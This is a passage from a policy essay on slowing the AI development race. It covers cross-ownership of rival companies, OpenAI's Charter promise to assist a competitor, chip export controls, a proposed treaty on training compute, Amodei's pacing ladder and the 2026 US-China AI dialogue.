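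He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American state project would leave out the other 95.8%. The Gini scale runs from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts such a project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal by this measure, and people too poor to own shares would have to rely on governments, charities or pension funds to hold some for them.

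Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of the company in top-class shares and the public held the other 99% in lowest-class shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but founders have good reasons to prefer a structure that keeps them in charge.

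Anthropic's 2026 share sale moved the industry towards part of this model. The public can now own some of the company but cannot outvote its founders on ordinary matters. OpenAI decided to wait. Sam Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything that was happening with safety (*OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, The Indian Express, 2026).

### Owning part of a rival

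The race models showed that sharing profits weakens the incentive to come first. Companies can share profits without merging if their owners hold shares in each other's companies. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, and the owners of each also hold a share *s* of the other. They receive 100(1 − *s*) if their own company wins and 100*s* if the rival wins. Winning is therefore worth 100(1 − 2*s*) more than losing, so each 1% of shares they exchange reduces this difference by 2.

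In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when their enmity is lower, meaning that they care less about which team wins. If two teams care only about money and each gives the other a fraction *s* of its shares, enmity falls from 1 to (1 − 2*s*)/(1 − *s*). The table applies this formula to the earlier case in which neither team knows its own or the other's capability.

| Share each holds in the other | Extra gain from winning | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
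|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 0.89 | 44% |
| 25% | 50 | 0.67 | 25% |
| One third | 33 | 0.5 | 0% |

In this case, exchanging one-third stakes is enough to make full precautions worthwhile for both companies, so they do not have to share everything equally. Exchanging only token stakes achieves much less.

However, owning shares in rival companies weakens the incentive to race only if the people making the decisions hold those shares. An investment fund with equal stakes in every AI company has little reason to care which one wins. A founder whose fortune is in one company still cares, and founders control several leading developers. Profits from a rival's success also can't replace the fame of being first. Money matters even less in rivalry between countries, which care more about security. Bostrom accepts that shares in American companies would not currently persuade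 China to give up its own AI programme, though he thinks they might make it a little less urgent.

There is also very little profit to share yet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. For now, a share is mainly a claim on future success, and its price may rise with every sign of rapid progress.

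Some rivals already profit from each other through supply contracts, but this is less helpful than having a share in a rival's profits, which makes losing less painful. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok models, under contracts that run into 2029. SpaceXAI therefore benefits when Anthropic can pay its bills, which may soften their rivalry. But a long pause in development that left Anthropic unable to pay would hurt both companies, so the contracts mostly reward them for continuing.

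### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

Companies could also agree to compete until one of them is close to success, then merge their efforts. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 Charter because it feared that late-stage AI development would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

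The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires it to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and Delaware News (2025) lists a similar condition from Delaware. But Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

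OpenAI has since stopped emphasising the promise. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* without repeating or withdrawing it. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but did not say it would ever give way to a competitor. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as the guide for its work. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the essay OpenAI published on 30 November favoured an industry "in which many companies can succeed" over a race with a single winner. The promise therefore still seems to be formally in place, but probably no one could make OpenAI keep it.

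OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met. It could say that a rival was not careful enough, or that OpenAI was just as close to success. Both would be easy to argue in 2026, when the leading companies were only months apart and all of them had had safety failures.

Financial incentives also discourage cooperation. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this encourages the foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. If OpenAI helped a competitor finish first, the foundation would probably not receive those additional shares, unless OpenAI got a large part of the competitor's profits in return.

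Even if OpenAI kept its word, one withdrawal would achieve little. With five projects, each carrying an independent 2% risk, the total risk would fall from 9.6% to 7.8%. It would fall by less if OpenAI's staff and chips helped the project they joined to take larger steps. In a stronger version, several companies would make the same promise and an outside body would decide when one of them had to stop. The companies would also have to settle the terms before anyone knew who was ahead, because a company that expects to win has no reason to offer its rivals a generous share.

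## What if a company or a country stays outside?

A voluntary agreement restrains only those who join it, and the developers most willing to take risks have the most reason to refuse. In the earlier example of five developers, a promise to avoid any step with a 5% chance of disaster would restrain only E, who accepts risks of up to 10%, because A, B, C and D would refuse such a step anyway. If E stays out, everyone still faces a 5% risk even though the other four have joined.

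Restraint can even make matters worse. If the four members also delay steps they would otherwise have taken, E may move into the lead, and the developer most willing to take risks will then be training the most capable models.

Some outsiders are not reckless. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everybody. He might join if he had a say in the rules. A country that is behind may refuse because joining looks like agreeing to stay behind. A government can compel a company on its own territory, as Amodei's proposed legislation would, but it has no such power over another state.

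### How long can members wait?

If the members are L months ahead of an outsider that continues at full speed, and they slow to a fraction s of their previous speed, their lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month. The outsider catches up after L/(1 − s) months.

| Members' lead | Full pause | Half speed | 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
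| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

A gentle slowdown gains no more time in total than a full stop, even though the last column looks generous. A developer two years away from a dangerous ability would reach it after 30 months at 80% speed, a delay of six months. An outsider that began six months behind would reach it at the same moment, or first if the members waited longer. As long as the outsider keeps up its speed, restraint by members alone can delay the first dangerous system by no more than the length of their lead.

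The United States' lead over China is therefore crucial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for work on alignment. On these figures, an American pause alone would be too short, but a joint pause might be long enough.

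The six-month estimate is rough and a year old. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot". The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), citing CNBC, that models from Chinese start-ups had been catching up faster in recent months. Public models may also be misleading, because developers in both countries can hold back their best work, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A lead measured in months depends on the follower's speed, so an outsider that doubles its pace closes a six-month gap in three months.

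Models whose weights anyone can download shorten the leading companies' lead over everyone else. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model, r1. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, judged that it matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed about four months earlier. One comparison from nearly two years ago is weak evidence about the gap in late 2026, which could be several months shorter or longer. The gap also matters differently for misuse than for competition, because someone who wants to misuse a model only has to download it, while a company that wants to overtake the leaders still needs chips and engineers.

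An outsider may slow down if the leaders pause, because followers learn from the leaders' products and papers. If half of an outsider's progress came from imitation and that half ended with the pause, the outsider would need a year to close a six-month gap. Nobody has measured well how much of a follower's progress comes from imitation, and the share probably falls as the follower catches up.

### Paying outsiders to join

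Members can offer an outsider something it wants. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and MacAskill's plan for an international project reserves shares for countries that respect its limits. Whoever supplies the benefit can withdraw it if the outsider breaks the bargain.

How much an outsider must be offered to join depends on what it thinks it would give up. A country that thinks it has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100 needs benefits worth more than 10, minus whatever it gains from a lower risk of disaster. If its leaders believe that the winner takes everything, almost no offer will be enough. Trump encourages that belief. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in November, "But whoever wins SI wins." ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.) Offering chips or advanced models as benefits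 can also speed up the race, since a country could accept them, learn from them and then leave.

### Cutting off chips

Exclusion instead penalises those who stay outside. The US Commerce Department can refuse export licences for advanced chips. On 16 November it extended its controls to require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Amodei wants to block shipments of chipmaking equipment to China as well, InfoCom reports.

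Amodei thinks the controls make pacing possible, because a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. He wrote in September that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory, since Amodei also says that worldwide pacing needs China's cooperation. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed Xiang's remarks from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, so both outlets had an interest in printing them. The objection is still reasonable, because a Chinese official who reads that the purpose of pacing is to keep his country behind has little reason to join.

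The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four inputs are the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. Fewer chips would still limit how far it could get, so chip controls can gain time even if the laggard keeps sprinting.

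Chip controls may not work for long. When the United States restricted launches for the Symphonie satellite, it strengthened the case for a European rocket, and the controls give China a similar reason to make its own chips. The American government also applies the controls unevenly. It lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence, and Trump has suggested allowing the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

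### Guarding the models

A company with a six-month lead loses it immediately if a rival steals its model's weights. Companies and their governments can protect weights without anyone else's agreement, and this is probably the least provocative measure, because it denies a rival only what it had no right to take. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is harder to prevent because a rival can collect the answers by posing as an ordinary customer. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed China's argument that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice. Tighter secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust a slowdown, because they can't see one another's progress.

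None of this affects models that a developer has deliberately made public. According to the podcast, roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one. The podcast also suggests that a major security incident might lead Beijing to restrict future releases, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

### Promises with conditions

A developer can promise restraint as long as its rivals also show it. OpenAI and Anthropic already make their safety rules depend on rivals' conduct, but they use this condition to excuse themselves from restraint. A better promise would commit a company to wait unless an outside body confirmed that a named rival had passed a set threshold. Only the company itself would enforce this promise unless a law or contract made it binding.

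If members promise not to race unless an outsider breaks away, a false alarm could lead them to resume racing. If they review the evidence every month and wrongly conclude 5% of the time that an outsider has broken away, there is a 46% chance that this will happen within a year. Requiring two separate sources before anyone acts would reduce that risk, but it would also give a real cheat more time.

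According to 观察者网, Amodei worries that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States greatly limited its AI because it trusted China to do the same, and China did not. He therefore insists on strict verification. He also wants any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies.

### A treaty against superintelligence

A treaty could bind states that no single government can compel. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted one to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. People could keep using existing AI.

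The treaty would limit training by the total number of calculations:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the coalition would have to approve the run and monitor it.
- Above 10^24, nobody could train a model at all.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's r1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods make it possible to train a more capable model with the same number of operations every year. Because methods keep improving, they would also ban some research on algorithms, which is harder to police than chips.

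Verification starts with finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Any group of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these buildings. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

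If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. A government that hid 10,000 of them, worth about $300 million at 2025 prices, could get there in a little over a day. The rules on chips are strict because inspectors could not expect to catch such a run in progress and would have to find the chips beforehand. The low limit provides some protection, because one secret run of that size would produce nothing very new. A run a thousand times larger would occupy the same hidden chips for about three years.

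Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions against countries that refuse to take part if benefits failed to persuade them. They also believe that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could "sufficiently suppress" any remaining development. That is plausible for a small country that imports its chips. But sanctions would do much less to punish a breach by either of the two powers, and the other's most obvious response would be to start training again. This may be why Scher and colleagues pay special attention to each power's own means of checking on the other, since early warning would at least limit the violator's head start.

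Scher and colleagues list several other drawbacks of the proposal: the world would lose useful inventions, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some authoritarian government might exploit the controls. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* also warns that international restraint could concentrate power or give ground unwisely to authoritarian regimes. A council of two governments that decides who may train AI would certainly be powerful. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, but a reader who puts the chance far lower could reasonably reject the proposal.

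### Would either country let inspectors in?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued before the September dialogue that neither the United States nor China would accept enforceable limits. The United States is home to most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept outside access to its confidential model weights and training methods. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors under the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

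Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They answer the objection about secrets partly by arguing that an inspector can count chips and check what kind of work they do without reading a model's weights. But an inspector with daily access to a data centre could learn a lot else, including about any military work the chips are doing. If devices on the chips could replace most visits, a treaty would be easier to accept, though both countries would first have to trust the devices.

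Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse than cooperating. Many people who study AI governance share that hope, but a crisis could also make governments more secretive. The Trivium podcast suggests that China might respond to a serious AI incident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off before sharing what had happened. The US government might do the same after an incident at an American company.

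### Amodei's ladder

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides coordination with authoritarian governments into four levels of increasing difficulty, which the Los Angeles Times describes. The last column of the table adds what each side would need to check.

| Level | Agreement | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether released models refuse to help |
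| 2 | Test models before release for cyber and biological dangers, perhaps through a global standards body | The tests, and whether the tested model is the one released |
| 3 | Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | What AI systems are doing inside data centres |
| 4 | Slow AI development substantially overall, or pause it | Training and research everywhere |

Amodei compares the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent. That treaty left out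 underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because even a device that could tell training from ordinary use would miss much of the activity that the third level is supposed to slow. An AI system writing code for its successor would count as ordinary use, so inspectors would have to see what the system was working on. The fourth level is politically harder but in one respect easier to verify, because under a complete halt any large training run would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

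An agreement at the first level does little to slow anyone, so outsiders can gain little advantage from it. Members' restraint gives outsiders a real opportunity only at the third and fourth levels, where countries would need the most intrusive checks.

### The US-China dialogue

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China had held its first dialogue on AI with the United States, during trade talks there (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

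*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council about a dialogue on AI. Both describe its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and promised one "in November 2026". Neither statement commits anyone to limit the development of AI.

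The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power grid, American officials would need a quick way to assure Beijing that it was an accident. An investor quoted in the same article asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

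Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is related to Amodei's second level, but sharing advice about tests falls far short of requiring them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Even if both leaders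 meant it, the agreement covers only the use of AI in war, so it would not slow the training of AI models.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for their next round of talks. Before that date, they were on record as having committed to talk, to set up the warning channel and, by Bessent's account, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. The last commitment, which is unwritten, is the only one that resembles even the first level of Amodei's ladder.

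The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, had urged both countries to use the September session of the talks to discuss loss of control and begin talking about pace, though it did not expect a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If he is right, the talks could become harder as that lead narrows, when they would also be more urgent.

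The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that China released an updated framework for AI risks in September while rejecting a slowdown on American terms. Schaefer thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A proposal that slowed both countries equally would meet that objection better than one designed to preserve an American lead, but Amodei and Bessent both insist on the lead.

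The dialogue also depends on a fragile trade relationship. China opposed the chip rule of 16 November and threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.
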